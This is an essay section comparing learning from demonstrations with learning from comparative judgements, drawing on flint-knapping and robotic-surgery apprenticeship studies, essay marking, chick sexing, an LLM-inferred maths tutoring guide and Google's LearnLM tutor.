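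In the flint experiment, the change from watching to basic teaching was partly that the tutor went from just making flakes to showing the pupil how. This change raised the share of viable flakes from 58% to 72%, the largest jump on that measure, although total quality did not rise. Some of the gain may have come from correction, because the tutor could also adjust the pupil's grip. The difference between doing and showing suggests that a letter from the firm's files and a letter the partner wrote to teach a junior are different kinds of evidence for anyone collecting written examples. A partner writing to teach might include the phone call so that the junior sees it, even if this client would not have needed it.

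Pupils had only five minutes to learn, and the benefits of speech faded along the chain. By the fifth person, pupils did about equally well in every condition. Later tutors said less and got more of it wrong, and knowledge of the striking angle disappeared especially quickly. Morgan and colleagues accept that the conditions might converge if people had long enough to learn, though they expect the gaps to widen first. They don't claim that imitation could never transmit the skill.

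### Surgeons who could see the operation

Trainee surgeons have years to learn and spend much of that time close to experts. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018), Beane describes more than two years of research on surgery with and without robots at five hospitals, followed by interviews at another 13. In a later account for IEEE Spectrum, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), Beane reports 478 hours of observation across 94 operations.

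In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands inside the patient, so trainees take part from the start. With the da Vinci robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything alone, controlling four arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. Trainees stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluid, or watched from a second console. They got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told the university's news service in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). All of them finished with permission to operate with the robot, but according to the academic paper *Shadow Learning* (2018), only a minority became competent.

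The residents got plenty of correction but lacked time at the controls. Senior surgeons frequently gave feedback to whoever was operating, in front of everyone, and sometimes took the controls back. One resident told Beane that losing the robot was like being a child sent to the corner in a dunce cap, whereas in open surgery "you're still working". The second console lets a senior surgeon hand over control, as in a driving instructor's car, but Beane wrote for Robohub that it brought no notable increase in residents' operating time at the hospitals in the study. Surgeons responsible for a patient's life are reluctant to let a beginner operate for long.

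The residents also saw only part of what the surgeon did. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* describes a resident watching the robot's arms on a screen, unable to see the surgeon's hands and feet. The resident can't tell when the surgeon disengages the controls to reposition their hands or presses a pedal to switch arms. In open surgery, the resident can see all of the surgeon's movements. Because Beane's residents didn't get a complete demonstration, their experience doesn't show that one would be useless.

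Residents who did become competent learned in three ways. Some concentrated on robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. Some spent long hours on simulators and watching recorded operations on YouTube. Many operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls these practices shadow learning because they went against the norms of surgical training and took place out of sight. At least one of them has since become official, as UCSF's curriculum for surgical residents (2025) expects them to practise on simulators whenever possible.

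The residents who operated with little supervision learned even though experts rarely corrected them. They may have learned from the operation itself, since a surgeon can see whether a stitch holds. But senior surgeons, not Beane, decided who practised more. They gave extra time at the controls to residents who could already operate well, so ability led to practice as well as practice to ability.

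In both the flint and surgery studies, watching did not make up for a missing part of apprenticeship. The flint pupils who only watched had stones to practise on but nobody to correct them, while the surgical residents had plenty of correction but very little practice.

### Modelling, coaching and fading

In 1989, the education researchers Allan Collins (no connection with the laser study), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman described how these parts fit together. Their chapter *Cognitive Apprenticeship* applies the methods of craft training to reading, writing and mathematics. The expert starts by modelling, or doing the whole task in front of the learner and, for mental work, explaining the thinking aloud. The expert then coaches the learner, watching them try and offering hints, feedback and further demonstrations. Fading is the gradual withdrawal of this help as the learner improves.

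On this account, the first demonstration gives the learner a picture of the finished task. Without it, a correction such as "too early" or "not enough" means little, because the learner doesn't know what the result should look like. The roboticists also found that a learner should get demonstrations before comparisons, but their reason was that demonstrations help a program choose better questions. The chapter also includes comparison in this kind of apprenticeship, but there the learners themselves compare their way of working with the expert's.

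The saying "see one, do one, teach one" sums up this sequence in traditional surgical training. With the robot, trainees could still largely watch, but they lost most of their chances to operate. The Glasgow physicists went through the whole sequence. They watched Checkhov, worked on their own apparatus while Checkhov commented, and eventually made measurements with no Russian present. Apprenticeship is good evidence that demonstrations work when combined with practice and correction, but weak evidence that they work on their own.

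### From apprentices to training data

None of these studies compared demonstrations with pairwise choices. The laser builders relied on contact with people who had built one, and they weren't given rankings of their failed lasers. In the flint experiment, tutors who used gestures often signalled approval or disapproval or directed the pupil's attention. Morgan and colleagues conclude that these simple signals are considerably more effective than observation alone. This suggests that wordless approval and disapproval can teach a lot, but the tutors were also demonstrating.

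A written answer also differs from a blow with a hammerstone because copying it takes no manual skill. A pupil who has seen a perfect flake still can't make one, but a language model that has learned to give the words of an expert's letter a high probability can produce the letter. The weak results for watching in the flint experiment therefore probably understate what written demonstrations can teach, at least for norms visible on the page. A finished letter doesn't show the work behind it, such as checking the amount due before writing, so the learner has to guess at that work, as learners had to guess from the flakes in the reverse-engineering condition.

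SFT isn't much like sitting at the second console either. It gives the model practice and correction on every word of the partner's letter, but in ordinary SFT the model always continues from the expert's words, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad opening it wrote itself. Comparisons between the model's own drafts do address its mistakes, but they are like a coach who only indicates which attempt was better and never takes over to show how.

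Adding one more condition to Morgan and colleagues' experiment could test that kind of coach. The tutor would watch the pupil strike the core twice and indicate the better strike, but never pick up a stone. If those pupils did as well after an hour as pupils who also saw a demonstration, the strong claim for demonstrations would look doubtful even in a craft that depends so much on the hands.

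## Learning standards by comparison: essay marking and chick sexing

Education researchers have a lot of experience with comparative judgement, a method they use mainly to grade students, not to teach them. A teacher reads two exam scripts, picks the better one and moves on to the next pair, without adding up marks. If these choices couldn't express a shared but unwritten standard, separate groups of teachers would rank the same scripts very differently.

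### How choices become a scale

The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose starting point in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) was that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting many times doesn't always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that every look at a sample gives an impression of its excellence, that these impressions vary around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at the time. If two samples have similar typical values, the judge will often switch between them, while a much better sample will nearly always win. The share of wins therefore measures how far apart the samples are:

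$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the typical values, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions of each sample vary. The correlation $r$ accounts for cases where a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples. $x_{12}$ is the first sample's share of wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2.

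The simplest version of the law assumes that impressions of every sample vary equally and independently. The gap, measured in units of $\sigma$, is then 1.41 times $x_{12}$. Suppose 84% of choices favour essay A over essay B, and 84% favour B over C. A is then 1.41 units above B and 2.83 above C, so the law predicts that about 98% of choices will favour A over C. This prediction can be checked against real choices, so the scale does more than count wins.

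The law describes a single judge, but Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's choices as long as the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the work. If half the partners in a firm love phone calls and half hate them, averaging their choices produces a standard that none of them holds.

Researchers now usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which works in much the same way. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, explain that judges need to compare only a fraction of the possible pairs. A hundred scripts make 4,950 pairs, but a common guideline is to collect ten choices per script, or 1,000 in all. Each script then appears in about twenty choices, because each choice involves two scripts. Closely matched pairs are the most useful. Comparing a script with one it has a 53% chance of beating adds about three times as much to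 the precision of its score as comparing it with one it has a 91% chance of beating.

The scores only place scripts relative to one another, so the best script in a weak class may still be poor. Examiners can fix this by mixing in scripts that already have an official grade. Similarly, the accountancy partner could compare each of the junior's drafts with an old letter that was only just fit to send.

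### How far the judges agree

In *The problem of assessing problem solving* (2015), Jones and Inglis asked four exam writers to produce a maths paper without worrying about how anyone would mark it. Their paper had more open questions than the usual English exam for 16-year-olds, and 750 students took it. Fifteen judges, from first-year PhD students to teachers with ten or more years in the classroom, then made 3,607 comparisons between pairs of scripts. They had no mark scheme and were told only to pick the student who seemed "most mathematically able". Five other judges made 1,250 comparisons among 250 of the same scripts. In both groups, each script appeared in about ten comparisons. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges were paid on the assumption that they would compare fifty pairs an hour, which allowed 72 seconds to read two 11-page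 scripts.

This is good evidence that quick choices can express a standard that teachers share, but weaker evidence that nobody could write that standard down. Experienced teachers also marked the scripts, using a specially written 16-page mark scheme, and agreed with each other slightly better than the judges did, at 0.91. Random error would keep two measures with those reliabilities from correlating much above 0.88, even if they measured exactly the same thing. The marks and the comparison scores correlated at 0.86 across all the scripts and 0.89 in the smaller set, so the choices could hardly have captured a norm that the marks missed. But the mark scheme often required markers to use their own judgment, so the marks drew on tacit standards too.

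When Jones and Inglis surveyed the judges afterwards, the 13 who replied rated originality and flair about as influential as formal notation. One admitted that it was hard not to be negative about students who wrote rude comments or drew silly pictures. A judge's choice reflects these reactions along with everything else that influenced it, and they can't be separated by looking at the choice alone. In a study by Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues, teachers explaining their choices between argumentative texts nearly always mentioned complex aspects of quality, but only about half of their explanations also mentioned whether the writer had followed the rules.

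The judges' expertise matters a great deal. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), Jones and Inglis summarise studies in which postgraduates who had dropped maths at 16 judged the same work as research mathematicians. The non-mathematicians were unreliable, and their scores matched the experts' only modestly. Students judging one another's work fell between the two groups. If the experts had been rewarding length or neat handwriting, the non-mathematicians should have done about as well.

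Published reliability figures need some care, because researchers use two statistics that often disagree. The more common one, scale separation reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that is left after subtracting the estimated error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The other measure, split-halves reliability, is easier to interpret. Researchers divide the judges at random into two groups, score the scripts separately from each group's choices and correlate the results. They repeat this many times and take the typical value. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both measures for 101 datasets and found medians of 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. The split-halves figure is somewhat too low,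 because each half has only half the choices to work with. But scale separation can be badly misleading. In an unpublished study with nine novice judges, it was a respectable 0.76 while the two halves correlated at only 0.26.

The highest figures come from adaptive methods, in which a program uses the results so far to choose the next pair. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. But choosing pairs this way can exaggerate the differences between scripts' scores, which raises scale separation. Among datasets with up to about fifty comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average of 0.92 for adaptive methods and 0.85 for the rest. They conclude that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and that researchers who report only scale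 separation should aim for at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. An earlier analysis of 49 education datasets gave higher estimates, with 10 to 14 comparisons needed for a reliability of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9.

Some of the method's success may come from averaging many judgments rather than from comparing scripts. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* points out that many judgments go into each script's score, whereas in ordinary marking one examiner usually reads a script once. Averaging over several people removes individual quirks whether they compare scripts or mark them one at a time.

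More comparisons don't help if the judges have no common standard. Three of Kinnear and colleagues' datasets had over 100 comparisons per item but still scored below 0.8 on scale separation. In all three, members of the public were tasting cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza. High agreement among professionals therefore suggests that they are applying a norm of the field and not just their own tastes, and a single expert's letter can't provide that evidence.

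### Standards that live in examples

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler has made the best-known case that written criteria can't fully convey a standard. *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989) deals with work that teachers judge on several criteria at once, rather than as simply right or wrong. For example, a rubric might list coherence as a criterion. This is little help to students who don't know what coherence looks like, and even those who do can't tell from the rubric how to weigh it against the other criteria. Sadler argues that the quality of a text is more than the sum of the qualities on the list. In 2002, Sadler concluded that "exemplars convey messages that nothing else can".

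Sadler wants students to work through several examples of different quality and ask what separates them, rather than copy a demonstration such as a model essay. A single excellent essay, like a single letter from the partner, doesn't show which of its features matter. A varied set combines the complete work missing from a bare verdict with the ranking missing from a single model answer. The good examples needn't come from an expert, since teachers usually take them from earlier students and contribute only the judgment of which are good.

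### Students who compared essays

Bouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison*, tested two ways of working through a set of example essays. Their 40 participants were business students at a Belgian college, writing in English as a foreign language. Each had half an hour with ten essays by the previous year's students, ranging from very weak to very good. Half the participants, assigned at random, scored essays one at a time on four criteria: content and structure, grammar, coherence, and vocabulary. The others saw essays in pairs and picked the better one. Both groups could comment on strengths and weaknesses, and then had up to 90 minutes to write their own essays.

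The students who compared got through more material. They took 2.9 minutes per pair, against 5.6 minutes for scoring a single essay, and on average saw every essay twice while the others saw only half of them once. The two groups largely agreed about which essays were good, with a correlation of 0.87. They differed in what they noticed when something was wrong:

| Share of comments on weaknesses that mentioned | Applying criteria | Comparing |
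|---|---|---|
| Content and structure | 57% | 76% |
| Grammar | 32% | 13% |
| Vocabulary | 31% | 10% |

Nine assessors then ranked the new essays, also by comparative judgement. The students who had compared essays wrote somewhat better ones, by 0.4 standard deviations, but with 20 students in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). Bouwer and colleagues calculate that a proper test would need at least 98 students per group.

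So the experiment shows that comparing directs attention to the larger features of a text, but leaves open whether it improves writing. It doesn't establish a gain in judging either, because nobody tested how well the students judged beforehand. The students who compared could also consult the teacher's criteria, so the contrast was between two ways of using the same list. They never found out which essays the teacher preferred, so whatever they learned came from studying the essays, not from an expert's verdicts. Afterwards they said they had missed having some indication of whether their choices were right.

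Other experiments isolate the benefit of comparing more cleanly. Bouwer and colleagues describe one by Gentner and others in which business students studied two negotiation cases. Students who compared the cases were more than twice as likely to use the strategy in them as students who analysed each case separately. Both groups had the same examples, so the difference came from comparing them. In another experiment, by Lin-Siegler and others, sixth-graders who saw both good and bad stories later wrote better stories than classmates who saw only good ones. They were also better at spotting what needed improvement in their own work.

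The sixth-grade study comes closest to testing demonstrations against comparisons, and demonstrations did worse. But the children who did best read good stories as well as bad ones, so the result supports adding a contrast to a demonstration but doesn't show that verdicts can replace the demonstration. Bouwer and colleagues had no group that saw one ideal essay or wrote without seeing any examples.

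Contrast doesn't always help, at least outside writing. In *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills*, Van Peppen and colleagues tested whether comparing correct and erroneous examples teaches people to avoid biased reasoning. Participants scored higher immediately after training than before it, and higher still after a delay, but none of the four conditions produced larger gains than the others.

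### One minute of instruction

Philosophers and psychologists often use chick sexing as an example of a skill that its experts can't explain. Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, so that they don't pay to feed males, which will never lay eggs. Professionals look at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

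Chick sexers also learned from verdicts that came with few reasons. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed professionals, who said that trainees sorted live birds and experts checked the results. As in pairwise comparison, the learner finds out which answer is right and has to work out why, although the trainee labels one bird at a time. Chick sexers took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and years to learn all the rare types.

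For almost two decades, Irving Biederman occasionally went back to a published figure with nine male chicks in one column and nine females in the other, but he could not find the rule that distinguished them. Nearly all the colleagues he asked had the same trouble, because they didn't know where in the figure to look for the difference.

Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important region in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. On a single sheet, they explained how to find the spot and described males as round, like a ball or watermelon, and females as flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet included two example pictures of each sex and took about a minute to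 read.

They then asked novices, students and faculty at two universities, to sort the 18 pictures twice. Those at one university read the sheet between attempts. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience also sorted the pictures.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices with no instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
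| Professionals | 72% | not tested |

The instructed novices were more accurate than the professionals, and they began to find the same pictures difficult. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 after. This suggests the sheet described much of what the professionals were looking for, although pictures that hide the shape of the bump would be hard for anyone using the sheet.

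The experiment doesn't show that a minute's reading can make someone a chick sexer. The pictures came from papers meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Even after Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted for how common each type is, the professionals' estimated accuracy was only 84%, far below their record with live birds. With a live chick, a sexer can press gently and watch the bump change shape. The experiment also didn't test the hand skills needed to expose the bump without harming the chick. Biederman and Shiffrar say their novices would probably not have matched professionals on the job.

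The result is still evidence against inferring from an expert's silence that a skill can't be put into words. Some sexers had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy", and Carlson could point to the right spot immediately. Much of this knowledge was tacit only in the sense that nobody had yet asked him to point and then written down what the examples had in common.

The case also shows that how useful a verdict is depends on what the learner already knows. When told "wrong" about a chick, a trainee who has read the sheet has only one bump to re-examine, rather than the whole bird. Likewise, the accountant's junior needed far fewer comparisons when given a list of features.

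Essays may have no feature like the bump. One visible contrast predicts a chick's sex well, and a sexer can check the answer by cutting the bird open. The quality of an essay depends on many interacting features and on what readers in a field accept. Biederman and Shiffrar acknowledge that when no simple contrast exists, people have to match new cases to remembered ones. Sadler's graded examples have the most to offer in such cases.

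### Judging well and producing well

A chick sexer's job is done once the chick is classified, but a writer who recognises a bad paragraph still has to write a better one, just as the flint pupils who could tell good flakes from bad still had to learn to strike them. Bouwer and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of quality may not transfer to students' own writing quickly or without help. They recommend that teachers discuss the comparisons with students and demonstrate how to apply the lessons when writing.

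A comparison reflects the judge's standard but doesn't by itself show the learner how to meet it. The learner can copy only what is in the winning response. Suppose two students both fail to prove a theorem, and an examiner picks the more promising attempt. The choice may be reliable and draw on the examiner's expert, tacit judgment about what makes a good start, but neither attempt contains the missing step.

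The learner then has to find the step by trying things and having the examiner compare the results, so the usefulness of the examiner's judgment depends on how easily the learner can make new attempts. The Belgian students had 90 minutes to write one essay and could not try again. A language model can write a thousand drafts in that time, so a reliable judge is far more useful to it than to a student, as long as at least one draft contains something worth choosing.

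## Maths tutors: drawing out what experts do but do not say

When an experienced maths teacher rewrites a novice tutor's reply, the new version may follow norms that the teacher never states. Someone who studied enough of these rewrites might find those norms and write them down. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had a language model try this, then compared its account of the teachers' judgment with the one the teachers had given in interviews.

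### Seven hundred mistakes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, collected 700 exchanges from an online service that tutors young children by text chat. Each exchange ends with a pupil's mistake, the reply a novice tutor sent, and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that he has ten left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. The teacher also praised the try, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

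Wang and colleagues worked with four teachers over several months to find out how they choose their replies. The teachers revised novices' replies to make them "more useful and caring", and explained at weekly meetings what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This work produced a three-step guide in which the tutor chooses from a list at each step. The tutor decides what kind of error the pupil made, such as a guess or a careless slip, then picks one of ten strategies, such as giving a hint, and then one of ten intentions, such as diagnosing the mistake.

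Other teachers then rated replies against the novices' originals, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). GPT-4 averaged 0.51 without the guide, 0.84 when it first chose an option at each step of the guide, and 0.26 when the options were chosen at random. The experienced teachers' own replies averaged 1.02, so GPT-4's replies still lacked something that theirs had. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models, but left those models' replies out of the results because they were so poor.

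### A guide written by a model

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether GPT-4o could infer more of the teachers' judgment from their replies than the teachers had stated themselves. They gave it 320 of the exchanges, as many as it could read at once, and asked it to write out the steps expert teachers go through before replying. The model's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues published, so it could not have included the teachers' own guide.

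They compared five conditions:

- **Inferred guide:** GPT-4o wrote it after reading the 320 exchanges. The version that Cho and colleagues later gave to novices has eight steps.
- **Three-step inferred guide:** GPT-4o wrote it from the same exchanges, but had to use three steps, like the teachers.
- **Unaided guide:** GPT-4o wrote it without seeing any exchanges.
- **Teachers' guide:** this is the set of menus from Wang and colleagues.
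- **No guide.**

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to the mistakes in 122 new exchanges. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. In the second study, novices with no experience of maths tutoring wrote the replies. Each condition had between 85 and 99 novices, and each novice replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring only. The gap is the teacher's score minus the novice's score for the same mistake, so zero means that the novices did as well as the teachers.

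| Guidance | Study 1: GPT-4o's gain over no guide (95% interval) | Study 2: novices' gap to teachers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred guide | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.85) | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
| Three-step inferred guide | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.76) | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Unaided guide | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.62) | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Teachers' guide | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
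| No guide | – | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |

The inferred guide beat the teachers' guide by 0.246 points in the first study (interval 0.11 to 0.38) and by 0.52 in the second. A simpler regression puts the second advantage at 0.44, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.83, so the inferred guide fairly clearly did better, but by an uncertain amount. The intervals for the gaps between novices and teachers are even wider, and Cho and colleagues caution that they don't show that any group of novices had caught up.

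The three-step inferred guide is the fairest comparison with the teachers' guide because both have the same number of steps. It did no better with novices (0.46 against 0.43), and its small lead in the first study was not statistically significant. Cho and colleagues conclude that a model must be free to choose the format to capture the nuances of expert judgment. But the two inferred guides came from the same exchanges, and the eight-step one still did better with novices by 0.55 points, which is at least as large as its lead over the teachers' guide. Nobody asked the teachers to write eight plain instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether theirs would have been worse.

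How much the exchanges helped also depended on the model. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, and again the inferred guide beat the teachers' guide. However, the three guides that each model wrote did not differ significantly in performance, including the one it wrote without access to any exchanges. These models' training may already have covered most of what they could learn from the replies. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the teachers' guide worked better than any guide the model wrote.

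When GPT-4o inferred its guide from only one to three exchanges, the resulting replies were erratic and scored near or below the teachers' own. Replies written with the guide it wrote without examples had scored about 0.4 points above the teachers', so a few examples seem to have been worse than none. The model may have mistaken the peculiarities of two or three replies for norms. With many more exchanges, the scores rose and then levelled off.

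### Mostly a matter of tone

In the first study, the inferred guide's advantage over the teachers' guide was 0.45 points for caring, 0.17 for usefulness and 0.12 for sounding human. Caring therefore accounts for about 60% of the total advantage, and the difference in usefulness was not quite statistically significant. The pattern was stronger with novices. The inferred guide narrowed the gap in caring by 0.82 points more than the teachers' guide did, and the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness.

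The first step in the inferred guide is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and the last is to give positive reinforcement. In the teachers' guide, "Encourage the student" is one of ten strategies and "Motivate the student" is one of ten intentions, so a tutor can follow the guide without doing either. The unaided guide also has two steps about confidence and tone, but they are vaguer and come near the end. About 60% of the replies novices wrote with the inferred guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the unaided guide.

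The teachers could probably have put this norm into words. Wang and colleagues had asked them to make replies more caring, so nobody at those meetings needed to propose that as a step. Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4 to be useful and caring in every prompt, including those that used the guide. Cho and colleagues used the guide without that instruction. The people who made the guide hadn't stated the norm in it because they already took it for granted, which is close to what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

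The inferred guide could also have been general advice that anyone could find on the web. Cho and colleagues tried replacing it with tips from two American universities on how to correct students. Overall, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well with these tips as with the inferred guide. One set of tips did significantly better on caring, while the inferred guide did better on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. So the exchanges contained something about teaching maths that general advice lacks. But the teachers' guide came close to the inferred guide on usefulness, so the teachers had apparently put much of this into words.

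GPT-4o's replies to maths mistakes scored about the same with advice on a different subject as with the teachers' guide. Replies written with a university writing centre's tips for tutoring people who write in English as a second language scored 0.26 points below those written with the inferred guide, and replies written with the teachers' guide scored 0.25 points below. Either the teachers' menus were a poor way to instruct a model, or the scores weren't very sensitive to expertise in teaching maths.

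### What the model and the novices saw

Cho and colleagues showed GPT-4o the novice's reply and the teacher's reply to every mistake, labelled each, and asked it to look at both. Each exchange was therefore a comparison as well as a demonstration, although they describe their method as learning from expert behaviour, which sounds like learning from demonstrations. In the cookie exchange, both replies praise the pupil, so comparing them suggests that the expert's contribution is the drawing.

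No condition used only the teachers' replies or only judgments between novices' replies, so the study can't show which part of the evidence GPT-4o needed. It also can't support the strong claim for demonstrations, because an expert wrote the winning reply in every pair. A useful follow-up would have teachers choose the better reply in pairs written by novices, then have a model infer a guide from those choices. If that guide also included advice to acknowledge effort and ask probing questions, the teachers' own writing would not have been necessary for inferring those norms.

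In the second study, even the novices with no guide saw three example exchanges, each completed with a teacher's reply. The other groups saw the same examples, along with a guide and an explanation of how two of its steps applied to each one. The no-guide condition therefore tested demonstrations alone, and it produced the largest gap of the five conditions. Novices who also got the inferred guide and its explanations did 0.93 points better.

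This fits the flint experiment, in which pupils learned more from tutors who could talk than from watching alone. Every group saw example replies before writing, so the result doesn't show that the three replies were useless. Three examples are also very few, and GPT-4o needed more. Some of the difference may also come from who was excluded from each group. Cho and colleagues excluded people who couldn't pick out steps that weren't in their guide. Those without a guide had no steps to remember, and 99 of the 100 recruits stayed in that group, compared with 85 to 94 in the others. The group with no guide therefore probably kept some careless participants whom this check would have removed.

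### Who did the scoring

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies and marked them, so its marks may have been biased towards its own writing. Cho and colleagues had a model from another company, Grok 4 Fast, mark the replies again, and the main results held. They also asked eight maths tutors with an average of nearly three years' experience to rate 40 replies without knowing where each came from. The tutors' ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness.

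That is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can tell good replies from bad ones, but the differences between guides are much smaller than that. The 40 replies came from seven sources, too few from each to check a difference of a quarter of a point, and the novices in the second study wrote none of them. GPT-4o was most reliable when scoring caring, which a stock phrase can signal, and less reliable when scoring usefulness, which depends more on knowing how to teach.

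GPT-4o may also have underrated the teachers. It scored their replies only about 0.04 points above its own unguided ones, whereas the human raters in the earlier study had scored the teachers' replies twice as high as unguided GPT-4's. The two studies used different models and scales, but Cho and colleagues had also changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that lead pupils to correct themselves over replies that provide the answer. Nobody had given the teachers that rule. One of them helped a pupil with 15 − 6 by counting down all the way to 9, which was clear and kind but gave the answer away. This doesn't affect the ranking of the guides, because every group of novices was compared with the same teachers' scores, but it does make "closing the gap" easier than it sounds.

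No pupil read any of the new replies, so neither study shows which of them would help a child learn.

### How Google trained a tutor

Google had to deal with unstated teaching norms on a larger scale when it developed LearnLM, a tutoring version of its Gemini model. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, first tried to describe good teaching in a prompt. This worked for simple rules, such as asking for a pupil's grade and choosing words to match, but they found most of teaching "too nuanced to be explained with prompting". Nor could they take a definition from existing research, because one review had drawn thirty principles from only nine sources, and the right combination depends on the subject and the pupil.

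The team turned to demonstrations, first by paying tutors to teach people over text chat. The transcripts were uneven, wandered off topic and showed habits that don't always suit an AI tutor, and the team did not use them for the final model. They worked with teachers to write a small number of "golden conversations" that showed every behaviour they wanted, and added dialogues in which a model played both tutor and pupil. This is the earlier distinction between a letter from the firm's files and one the partner writes to teach a junior, and here the examples written to teach were more useful. But the team wrote the golden conversations from a list of behaviours to include, so they partly demonstrated norms that someone had already put into words.

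Jurenka and colleagues found that examples that came more from humans taught style, such as when to encourage a pupil and when to pause, while more synthetic examples taught more substantive skills, such as identifying and correcting mistakes. They don't report an experiment that separates the effects of the two kinds of example. Still, their experience resembles the result with the inferred guide, where the clearest gain was also in how tutors spoke to pupils.

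The first LearnLM used no preference data about teaching. The team already thought reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards, was the most promising approach, but reliable preferences were hard to get. Several replies to a pupil may be equally good, so raters disagree, and it wasn't clear whether to ask pupils, teachers or both. The team's choice to start with demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about whether demonstrations or preferences contain more information.

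By the end of the year the team had added raters' preferences to the training while keeping the dialogues. *LearnLM* (2024) calls a tutor's ideal behaviour "prohibitively difficult to define", because good practice in one classroom may contradict good practice in another, and leaves the definition to teachers and developers. Each training dialogue now opened with an instruction describing the kind of teaching it contained. Raters judged how well the model's replies followed such instructions. The team trained a reward model on these judgments, then trained the LearnLM model to score well on it.

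The team reports that fine-tuning on the dialogues helped "somewhat" and that reinforcement learning was "significantly more effective". They explain that raters' judgments often contain subtle distinctions in how a reply interprets an instruction over a long conversation. This counts against the view that only demonstrations convey the subtle part of a norm. But the team gives no figures for the comparison, and the two methods differ in more than their data, since only reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies. The raters also had a written instruction, so they were judging how to apply it, which is a narrower task than judging good teaching without one.

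A later test shows why it matters who makes the comparisons. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), 189 educators played pupils and talked to two AI tutors in turn. They rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally on which had better helped them reach their learning goal, but other experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it a poor tutor. The people playing pupils also knew what good teaching looks like, but playing a pupil seems to have made them less likely to apply that knowledge.

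### What tutors still changed

Before Google built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini, the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi tested the model with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Seventeen human tutors checked all its messages before pupils saw them, and could approve, edit or replace each one. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts while changing two characters at most.

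The other drafts show what was still missing after training on both demonstrations and preferences. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of the tutors' edits, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor said the model's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that pupils noticed. A rule such as "acknowledge the pupil's effort" would not have fixed these problems, since the skill is recognising when encouragement or another question has stopped helping.

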